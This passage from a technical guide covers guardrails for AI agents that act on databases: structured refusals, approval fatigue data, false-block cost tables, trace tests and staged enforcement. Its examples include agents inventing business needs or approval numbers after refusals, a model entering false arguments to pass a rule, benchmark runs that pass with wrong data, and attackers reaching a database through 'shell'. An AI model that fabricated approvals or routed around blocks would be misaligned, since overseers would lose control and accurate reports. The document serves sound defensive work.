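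For open-weight models, MENTOR can also act while the model is writing a call, as Agent-C does. It sets the probability of unsafe tool names to zero and raises the probability of progressing ones. With this version, Llama checked the stock, found cheese and gave it to the patient. An operator should be careful about using this method for deletions, because once the backup succeeded, MENTOR would raise the probability of `delete_records`, and raise it further each time the model did something else first. It is safer to suggest the backup and let the model decide whether to delete.

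### Writing a useful refusal

An operator can tell an agent which step is missing without building a graph. American Express' *Improving Correctness in Agentic AI with Execution Guardrails* (2026) describes a check that returns a structured refusal with a consistent error code and the missing prerequisite. In its example, an agent tries to transfer money before the approval step is complete. After the refusal, the agent can complete that step, change its plan or pass the problem to someone else. The article presents a design without measurements.

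For the database agent, a refusal could look like this:

```json
{
  "decision": "refused",
  "code": "BACKUP_MISSING",
  "rule": "Back up a database before deleting its records.",
  "next_call": {
    "tool": "create_backup",
    "arguments": { "database": "customers" }
  },
  "retry_allowed_afterwards": true
}
```

A permanent block should return a different code and omit `next_call`. The response should state that no later step will make the action acceptable and instruct the model to report the problem to the employee. Otherwise, the model may keep looking for a prerequisite that doesn't exist. Consistent codes also let the operator count how often each rule stops a call.

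Refusals can also encourage a model to invent facts. In Anand and colleagues' flight example, the booking tool itself rejected business class and indicated that booking it required an urgent business need. Agents without a guardrail often made one up. A message that reads only "approval number required" might likewise lead the database agent to invent a number. The message should name the tool that requests approval, and the check should look up the number in a record the agent can't write to.

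The harness also needs a limit on refusals. In Claude Code's auto mode, a refusal includes an instruction to look for a safer approach and not to work around the block. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the harness asks a person after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. If nobody is present, it ends the process. Unlike soft-block, this limit lets a person step in when a task stalls.

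### How often people approve

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic had earlier reported 93%. By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval.

A high approval rate doesn't by itself prove that people are careless. If only 20 of 10,000 calls are harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.8% of the calls. People may also reject a safe plan because they dislike its design. A better test is to show people a dangerous command and see whether they refuse it.

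Anthropic tested how often people refuse dangerous commands, using 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command, which would not have run even if approved. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the classifier in auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

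The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were taking part in a study, so they had less to lose than an engineer looking after a live database and may have assumed that nothing dangerous could happen. Anthropic ran the study on its own product and used the result to justify a new default. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how a careful database administrator would perform. The decline during sessions is harder to dismiss, though testers who click quickly may also see the most prompts.

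Many users avoid permission prompts. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions start in the mode that skips permission checks, and that 62% of users have either used that mode or selected "don't ask again" for a shell command. In Claude Code, selecting "don't ask again" can save a permanent rule for the whole repository, so one hurried answer can approve many later calls.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the action. Some reports fall into both groups. For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the script may contain any code.

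Approval habits also change in code review. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) follows 400 people who each reviewed at least ten code changes written by agents, and finds that approval rose while scrutiny declined. Some of the rise could come from better code or justified trust, and reviewing code differs from answering a prompt. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions against treating repeated approval as trust, since it may also come from fatigue or pressure to deliver.

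Experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt the agent more often, according to research cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). This may be another way of supervising the agent. Interrupting can work when a long coding task is going in the wrong direction, but it would have been little help to PocketOS, where the deletion took nine seconds.

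### Asking fewer and better questions

The simplest way to reduce habitual approval is to stop asking about safe actions. The remaining prompts should describe the effect of the call, which Grigorev didn't know when he agreed to `terraform destroy`. For the database agent, a useful prompt would be:

> Delete 812 customers from the production database. All closed their accounts before October 2021. A tested backup from 09:04 contains all 812. Restoring them would take about 20 minutes.

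The harness should get these facts from the database and the backup record, because a model that has chosen the wrong customers may also describe them wrongly. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends telling people whether they can recover from an action, and requiring stronger warnings or extra confirmation when they can't.

An operator can also ask a person to decide on a whole plan at once instead of on each step. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes tools that do this, and others that let a person edit a call before approving it. An employee could then reduce a deletion from 812 customers to ten as a trial. If the employee approves a plan, the harness must still check that each call matches it, so that a plan to delete closed accounts doesn't allow the agent to delete current ones.

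Giving a reason for a refusal helps the agent continue. In Claude Code, a person who refuses a call can add a comment. The model receives the comment as the reason for the refusal and keeps working. If the person refuses without a comment, the main agent's turn ends.

Approval prompts only work when someone is there to answer them. If the agent runs at night, a prompt either waits until morning or times out. The operator should treat a timeout as a refusal and, if a job needs approval, schedule it for working hours.

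### The cost of 119 stops

Even an accurate rule can produce mostly false blocks if harmful calls are rare. Suppose the agent makes 10,000 calls in a month, and 20 of them would delete customer data that no backup contains. A rule catches 95% of these harmful calls and wrongly stops 1% of the other 9,980:

```
harmful calls stopped:     20 × 0.95 =  19
legitimate calls stopped: 9,980 × 0.01 ≈ 100
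all stops:                19 + 100   = 119
justified stops:          19 / 119   ≈ 16%
```

The rule misses one harmful call, and about five of every six stops are false blocks.

Anthropic's published error rates for its classifier lead to a similar result. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls and missed 17% of dangerous actions, though Anthropic had only 52 such actions to test. With the same mix of calls as above, it would stop about 17 harmful calls and 40 legitimate ones, so about 30% of its stops would be justified.

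The right response depends on the cost of a stop and the cost of a harmful call that runs. The following example uses these assumptions:

- When a hard block leaves the agent stuck, a person spends 15 minutes sorting out the task and doesn't repeat the harmful call.
- When the refusal names a missing backup, the agent makes one in a minute and tries again. The deletion is then no longer harmful, because a copy exists.
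- After a soft warning, which takes one minute, the model repeats every legitimate call and a quarter of the harmful ones.
- A hurried person spends one minute on a prompt and catches 13.6% of harmful calls, like Anthropic's testers. A careful person spends five minutes and catches 90%.

The last two columns show the total time in hours if each harmful call that runs takes one hour or 100 hours to fix. For simplicity, the totals count a minute of the agent's time as equal to a minute of a person's.

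| Response | Harmful calls that run | Hours spent on stops | Total, 1 hour per harmful call | Total, 100 hours per harmful call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 20 | 0 | 20 | 2,000 |
| Hard block, a person sorts it out | 1 | 30 | 31 | 130 |
| Hard block, the agent makes a backup | 1 | 2 | 3 | 102 |
| Soft warning | 5.8 | 2 | 8 | 577 |
| Approval by a hurried person | 17.4 | 2 | 19 | 1,744 |
| Approval by a careful person | 2.9 | 10 | 13 | 300 |

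A hard block that leaves the agent stuck saves time over having no rule only when the damage from a harmful call takes more than about 1.6 hours to repair. A soft warning loses less time than such a block until the repair takes about six hours. That advantage depends on the model recognising when a legitimate call has been wrongly flagged, which nobody has shown it can do reliably. If the model drops those calls too, someone has to finish the tasks and the advantage disappears.

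The hard block that lets the agent make a backup has the smallest downside in both cases. So for an ordering rule, making the condition easy for the agent to meet matters more than choosing between a warning and a prompt. This doesn't apply to permanent blocks, which have no condition to meet.

Asking a hurried person to approve calls is barely better than having no rule. The rule flags the 119 suspicious calls, but the person approves most of the harmful ones. Asking so rarely should reduce fatigue, but even at the testers' early refusal rate of 17%, about 17 harmful calls would still run.

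The operator can also reduce false blocks by applying the rule to fewer calls. Suppose all the harmful calls are among 200 deletion requests, and the other 9,800 calls are queries and backups that the software can recognise with certainty. If the rule checks only the 200 requests, with the same error rates, it stops 19 harmful calls and about two legitimate ones, so about 90% of its stops are justified.

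### Choosing a response

After sorting actions by whether their effects can be undone, an operator also needs to know what share of a rule's stops are justified. The rule's error rate on individual calls isn't enough, as the 119 stops show. For a new rule, the operator can estimate this share by logging the calls the rule would have stopped and having someone review them.

The table assumes that software can check the rule's condition. If only a person can judge the condition, such as whether an employee meant to delete 5,000 customers, the call needs an approval prompt that shows what the call would do. Ending the run is rarely the right response to a single violation. It makes sense mainly when the agent keeps trying to get around a block and nobody is available to take over.

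| Can the operator undo the action? | Most stops are justified | Most stops are false blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, within minutes | Soft warning | Log the call and let it run while someone narrows the rule |
| Yes, with hours of work | Hard block that names the next step | Hard block if the agent can meet the condition itself; otherwise a soft warning while someone narrows the rule |
| No | Hard block; a person carries out any exception | Hard block if the agent can meet the condition itself; otherwise a person does the legitimate work until someone narrows the rule |

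## Testing the rules before and after deployment

A well-chosen response to a violation doesn't help if the rule is wrong. An operator can find many mistakes before the agent runs by running the rule on invented action histories and comparing its verdicts with the ones a person expects. Other mistakes appear only during real work, so testing has to continue after deployment.

### Short traces with expected verdicts

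Each trace in the table below ends with a proposed deletion from `customers`. The rule under test requires a verified backup of the same database in the last 24 hours, with no import since. Deletions after the backup don't invalidate it. Someone who knows the procedure should fill in the verdicts before reading the formal rule, to avoid copying its mistakes.

| | What happened before the deletion | Expected verdict | Mistake the trace exposes |
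|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Refuse | The rule never triggers |
| 2 | A verified backup of `customers` an hour ago | Allow | The rule refuses everything |
| 3 | A verified backup of `test_customers` | Refuse | The rule ignores which database the agent copied |
| 4 | A backup that ended in "disk full" | Refuse | The rule counts attempts |
| 5 | A backup that finished, but with an empty copy | Refuse | The rule counts untested copies |
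| 6 | A verified backup 24 hours and one minute ago | Refuse | The time limit is missing or too long |
| 7 | A verified backup 23 hours and 59 minutes ago | Allow | The time limit is too short |
| 8 | A verified backup, then an import that failed halfway | Refuse | The rule counts only completed imports |
| 9 | A verified backup, then an import into `test_customers` | Allow | Any import cancels every backup |
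| 10 | A verified backup, then an import that the gateway refused | Allow | Refused calls count as changes |
| 11 | A verified backup, then one deletion | Allow | Deletions count as changes |
| 12 | A verified backup, with an import that ran while the agent was making it | Refuse | The rule looks only for imports after the backup finished |

Most of the traces are near misses, which differ from a correct history in one detail. For trace 11, the company also has to decide whether every deletion needs a new backup. If it does, the expected verdict is "refuse" and the rule has to change.

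The Dogwood version of the rule fails trace 12, so the database function has to catch that deletion. The operator should therefore run the table twice, first against the rule alone and then against the complete system with a test database. The second run uses real tool calls, so it can include deletions the model attempts through `run_query` or `shell`.

The table needs a test too. The operator can break the rule on purpose, for example by removing the comparison of database names or doubling the time limit, and check that at least one verdict changes. If the table included only backups that were one hour and three days old, a rule with a 48-hour limit would still pass.

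### Mistakes in AWS's banking example

AWS's documentation includes a table of request sequences and decisions after most of its example rules. AWS's launch post does the same for its banking agent, but in the copy republished by the AI hub of HKU SPACE, a Hong Kong college, several of the rules don't match their descriptions. Some of these mismatches may be copying errors, so they are better evidence of what trace tests can catch than of what AWS originally published.

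| What the AWS post requires | What the printed rule does | A trace that exposes the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Trades in one session stay within $60,000 | Adds up the `cost` argument of price lookups | Trades of $15,000, $22,000 and $30,000 |
| The portfolio number in a trade matches one that the profile lookup returned | Compares the profile numbers in the two calls | A lookup that returns portfolio 8821, then a trade in portfolio 3347 with the same profile number |
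| The market price is at most one minute old | Requires a price at most 30 seconds old | A trade 45 seconds after the lookup |
| The agent loads the client's profile and portfolio before any trade | Applies to rebalancing a portfolio, but not to trades | A trade as the first call |

Running the traces in the post's tables would have exposed the first two mistakes. It wouldn't have exposed the third, because the traces test prices that are four seconds and two minutes old, and limits of 30 seconds and one minute give the same verdicts on both.

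AWS's documentation contains sound versions of the first two rules. Its budget rule adds up the transfer amounts themselves, and its account rule compares the transfer's destination with the account number that a lookup *returned*. Dogwood's compiler would catch the faulty cap only if the price lookup has no argument called `cost`.

Another rule is meant to stop the agent from buying a security and then selling it at a loss, but the traces in its table test a sale followed by a purchase. The rule also takes the profit from the sale's arguments, which the model writes, so a losing sale would pass if the model entered a profit of zero.

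The operator also has to test the rules together, because the printed rules are all permits and AWS allows a call if any one of them matches. If the agent's first call is a $10,000 trade, the printed cap permits it even though the profile and price are missing, because the cap's total is zero when there are no price lookups.

### Rules that leave no way to finish

Rules can also block a task without disagreeing about any single call. Suppose the company's privacy officer adds a rule that nobody may copy customer records past their five-year retention date. An employee then asks the database agent to delete exactly those records:

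```
create_backup    refused: the copy would contain expired records
delete_records   refused: no current backup exists
run_query        allowed, but changes nothing
```

The agent can send queries all day without finishing. Each rule is reasonable, and a person has to decide which one takes priority. The company might permit a backup of expired records if the storage system deletes it after 30 days.

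A short script can search for such dead ends. It starts with an empty history, tries every kind of call with every possible result, and records each resulting state, which is the part of the history that the rules depend on. It repeats this from each new state until it finds no more. The operator then checks that some sequence of permitted calls leads from each unfinished state to a completed task. The search is small for the backup rule, which has only two states per database, but it grows quickly when rules use running totals or time limits.

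Existing tools cover part of this. AWS's automated checks look for mistakes such as conditions that no call could satisfy, according to *AWS Bedrock AgentCore* by the consultancy Mantel Group. But Cedar's analysis doesn't cover Dogwood's temporal conditions (InfoQ, 2026), so the operator needs to check those with trace tests or a separate search.

Dogwood can make an action impossible when no policy permits its prerequisite, because AWS never records a `response` for a refused call. None of the seven banking rules permits the profile lookup that must come before loading a portfolio, so the agent can never load one unless another policy allows the lookup.

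A rule can also match the request it is checking and so always refuse it. The single-use approval rule would have done this if it had used `request` instead of `response`. AWS warns in its documentation of the same mistake in a rule that forbids a transfer within one minute of the last completed one. Testers can catch both faults by including in the test table at least one trace in which the agent should finish the task.

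### Translating a written procedure into rules

Many companies already have their rules in ordinary English, and a language model can translate them into formal rules. The English wording often leaves out details the formal rules need. For example, "make sure there is a recent backup before deleting customers" doesn't define "recent" or specify which database the agent must copy.

AWS advises authors to state whether they mean an attempt or a successful result, how far back the rule looks, which field connects the events, and exactly where a limit falls. A better version of the sentence would be:

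> Refuse a deletion from a database unless `create_backup` has returned a verified copy of that database within the previous 24 hours and the agent has not attempted an import into the database since then.

AWS's authoring tool splits a document into single rules, sets aside any that Dogwood can't express, translates the rest and runs the compiler. If the compiler reports an error, the tool retries the translation, up to a fixed number of rounds. Setting rules aside early prevents the tool from turning an impossible request into a valid rule that enforces something else. For example, Dogwood can block a note that contains a Social Security number, but it can't remove the number.

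The post gives no error rate for the tool. Its printed rules also omit the `eventResource` field, which AWS's documentation requires in every temporal condition. AWS may have shortened them for readers, but an operator shouldn't copy them unchanged.

MENTOR, a system by Anand and colleagues, also tests the meaning of its translations. One model translates the manual into formal rules. A second reads the manual separately, writes test traces and labels each as compliant or not. Ordinary software runs the rules on the traces and returns any disagreement to the translator, which can correct the rule or argue from the manual that the label is wrong. A third model settles any remaining disputes. The loop ends when the rules and labels agree or after a fixed number of rounds.

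This resembles the method behind the backup table, except that a model replaces the person who knows the procedure. But the models may misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way, and Anand and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between models doesn't prove the rules correct.

The choice of translator made a large difference in some of their tests. On company operations, an agent running Qwen3 completed 64% of tasks in all three attempts when Claude Opus 5 had translated the manual, but 34% when Qwen3.8 had. In the shop, however, Gemma 4 scored between 30% and 35% with rules from any of four translators. These figures measure how well agents worked under the rules, not what share of the rules was wrong.

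An agent can also perform worse with translated rules than with no rules. Anand and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 write AgentSpec rules in two ways for 39 patient-treatment tasks. Without rules, Qwen3 completed 44% of the tasks in all five attempts. With rules written by AgentSpec's own method, which works from a few example tasks, it completed 23%. With AgentSpec rules from MENTOR's loop, it completed 41%, and with MENTOR's own rules, 69%. The sample is small, but the result is a good reason to compare every translated set with an agent that has no rules.

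A correct rule can still fail if it is given wrong facts. MENTOR uses another model, the labeler, to turn the user's request and any free-text tool results into facts the rules can check. Qwen3 completed 80% of the patient tasks in all three attempts with GPT-4.1 as the labeler, but only 2% to 7% with five open-weight models that had no special training for the job. Trace tests that supply ready-made facts would miss this failure, so some tests should begin with the employee's actual words.

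Kamath and colleagues report that frontier models can translate plain-language policies into Agent-C's rules, which would save rule writers much of the work. But the refund rule, which they consider a faithful translation, accepts a gift card that doesn't exist. Testing the rule on a single trace with an invented card number would expose the problem.

### Benchmarks that ignore arguments

A benchmark can also pass an agent that did the wrong thing. SOP-Bench tests whether agents follow companies' standard operating procedures. In its patient-intake tasks, the agent looks up facts such as whether a patient's insurance is valid, then sends the results to the `registerPatient` tool.

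Anand and colleagues found that the benchmark's simulated `registerPatient` ignores its arguments and always returns the correct answer stored for that patient. The scorer reads only the tools' outputs, so an agent can look up the insurance, enter the wrong status and still pass.

Anand and colleagues ran 35 SOP-Bench tasks five times without a guardrail. Of the runs that the benchmark counted as successful, 68% of Qwen3's and 48% of Llama 3.1's contained a registration that didn't match the lookup results. None did with MENTOR's text feedback, because one of MENTOR's rules blocks such registrations. A comparison based on the benchmark's score would therefore understate the value of checking arguments, so Anand and colleagues left SOP-Bench out of their main results.

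The operator's own tests could have the same fault. If a simulated `delete_records` always returns "812 customers removed", a test will pass even when the agent selects current customers for deletion. The simulated tool should delete rows from a small test database, and the test should check which customers remain.

### Log-only operation and staged enforcement

In log-only mode, the check records the decision it would have made but doesn't enforce it. AWS's reference page *API GatewayPolicyEngineConfiguration* recommends testing rules this way first to avoid unintended refusals. An operator can also put a single new rule in log-only mode, so that its matches appear in the gateway's traces and metrics without affecting decisions, while the other rules stay in force. Switching the whole policy engine to log-only would turn off every existing protection, and AWS advises against doing that in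 production.

Putting the backup rule in log-only mode allows deletions without a backup if the rule is a `forbid`. If it is a `permit` and no other `permit` covers deletions, log-only mode should block all deletions, because the gateway refuses any action that no active rule permits.

Log-only results can also exaggerate the number of refusals a history-based rule would cause. Suppose the agent makes ten deletions without a backup, and the log records ten violations. With enforcement, the gateway would refuse the first deletion, and if the agent then made a backup, all ten could run. The log can't show whether the agent would make the backup or look for a way around the rule, so the operator has to test this with enforcement on, using a copy of the database.

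If a rule protects against permanent loss, the operator shouldn't run its log-only period on unprotected production data. Instead, they can replay old traces through the rule, or have a person carry out deletions until the trial ends. If the agent never needs an action, the operator can enforce a permanent block on it from the first day.

PGXN's *ADR-003* (2026), a design record for a small PostgreSQL extension, adds a stage between logging and enforcement in which the model gets a warning instead of a refusal. New installations start in log-only mode, and the record recommends enforcement in production after a trial period. Warnings can show how the model reacts, but they won't reliably stop a deletion. For the backup rule, a better middle stage is to enforce it on one kind of deletion job and review every refusal before extending it to the rest.

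### What to measure after deployment

The operator should count violations using a source other than the check itself, because the check will always report that none got through. For example, a nightly job can compare the database's own log of deleted customers with the contents of the backups. If a deleted customer appears in no backup, the deletion was a violation, whichever tool removed the record.

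To find what share of the stops were false blocks, someone has to review the refused calls, or a random sample if there are many. The operator should also ask employees about unfinished jobs, because someone may give up on the agent and delete the records by hand without reporting a problem.

A completed task means that the right customers are gone and all the others remain. The agent's final message isn't enough to establish this.

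Measurements of delay can mislead if they leave out the extra calls an agent makes after a refusal. AWS's gateway metric `TemporalLatency`, for example, covers only the time the gateway spends evaluating temporal rules. The next table uses Anand and colleagues' figures for Llama 3.1 on company operations. The last column is the time per call multiplied by the number of calls, then divided by the share of tasks completed.

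| Guardrail | Seconds per call | Calls per task | Tasks completed | Seconds per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 4.8 | 26% | about 11 |
| AgentSpec | 0.57 | 7.4 | 34% | about 12 |
| MENTOR | 0.73 | 8.7 | 61% | about 10 |
| DynaGuard | 3.01 | 18.1 | 20% | about 270 |
| Progent | 30.70 | 5.0 | 27% | about 570 |

MENTOR more than doubled the time per attempt, but so many more attempts succeeded that the time per completed task hardly changed. With DynaGuard, each call took about five times as long, and each completed task took about 25 times as long.

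If refusals fall, the agent may have improved or the rule may have stopped working. To check that the rule still works, the operator can schedule a daily job that tries to delete data from a test database without backing it up first and alerts someone if the deletion succeeds. The operator should also rerun the whole trace table whenever the model, a tool or a rule changes.

### What 300 clean runs show

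Suppose the agent completes 300 test runs without a violation. If each run has the same chance *p* of a violation and the runs are independent, the probability of seeing none is:

```
(1 − p)^300

for p = 1%:   0.99^300 ≈ 0.049
```

An agent that breaks the rule in 1% of runs would therefore still produce 300 clean runs about 5% of the time. Setting the probability to exactly 5% gives the upper limit at 95% confidence:

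```
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.00994, or about 1%
```

If no test run breaks a rule, the upper 95% confidence limit on the violation rate is roughly three divided by the number of runs. At 200 deletion jobs a month, a true rate of 1% would mean an average of two violations a month, which is too many if each could destroy data permanently. To bring the limit down to 0.1%, the operator needs about 3,000 runs without a violation.

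The runs also have to be independent. A session with 300 calls counts as one run, because an early mistake affects everything after it. Repeating one task 300 times shows how reliable the agent is on that task, but little about how reliable it is on others.

In the Agent-C experiment, no model completed a forbidden request in 34 adversarial tasks, each run three times. If all 102 runs were independent, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of forbidden completions would be about 2.9%. If repeating a task adds no new information, the limit is about 8.4%, based on 34 runs. Agent-C's proof is much stronger evidence than these trials for calls that its rules cover, but the trials are useful for assessing harm that the rules don't describe.

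Even 3,000 clean runs wouldn't show how often an attacker who adapts would succeed. The calculation assumes that future attempts resemble the tested ones, but an attacker learns from each refusal and changes the next attempt. Suppose the gateway stops 300 attacks that all use `delete_records`. Those tests don't show whether an attacker could reach the database through `shell`. If the attacker finds that route, the next attack may succeed, and so may every repetition of it.

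A better test is to give skilled people the rules, the list of tools and a fixed amount of time to cause a forbidden deletion in a test copy. If they fail, the operator can report who tried, what they knew and how long they spent, but not a percentage. If they succeed, the operator should block the route they used, add the trace to the test table and let them try again.
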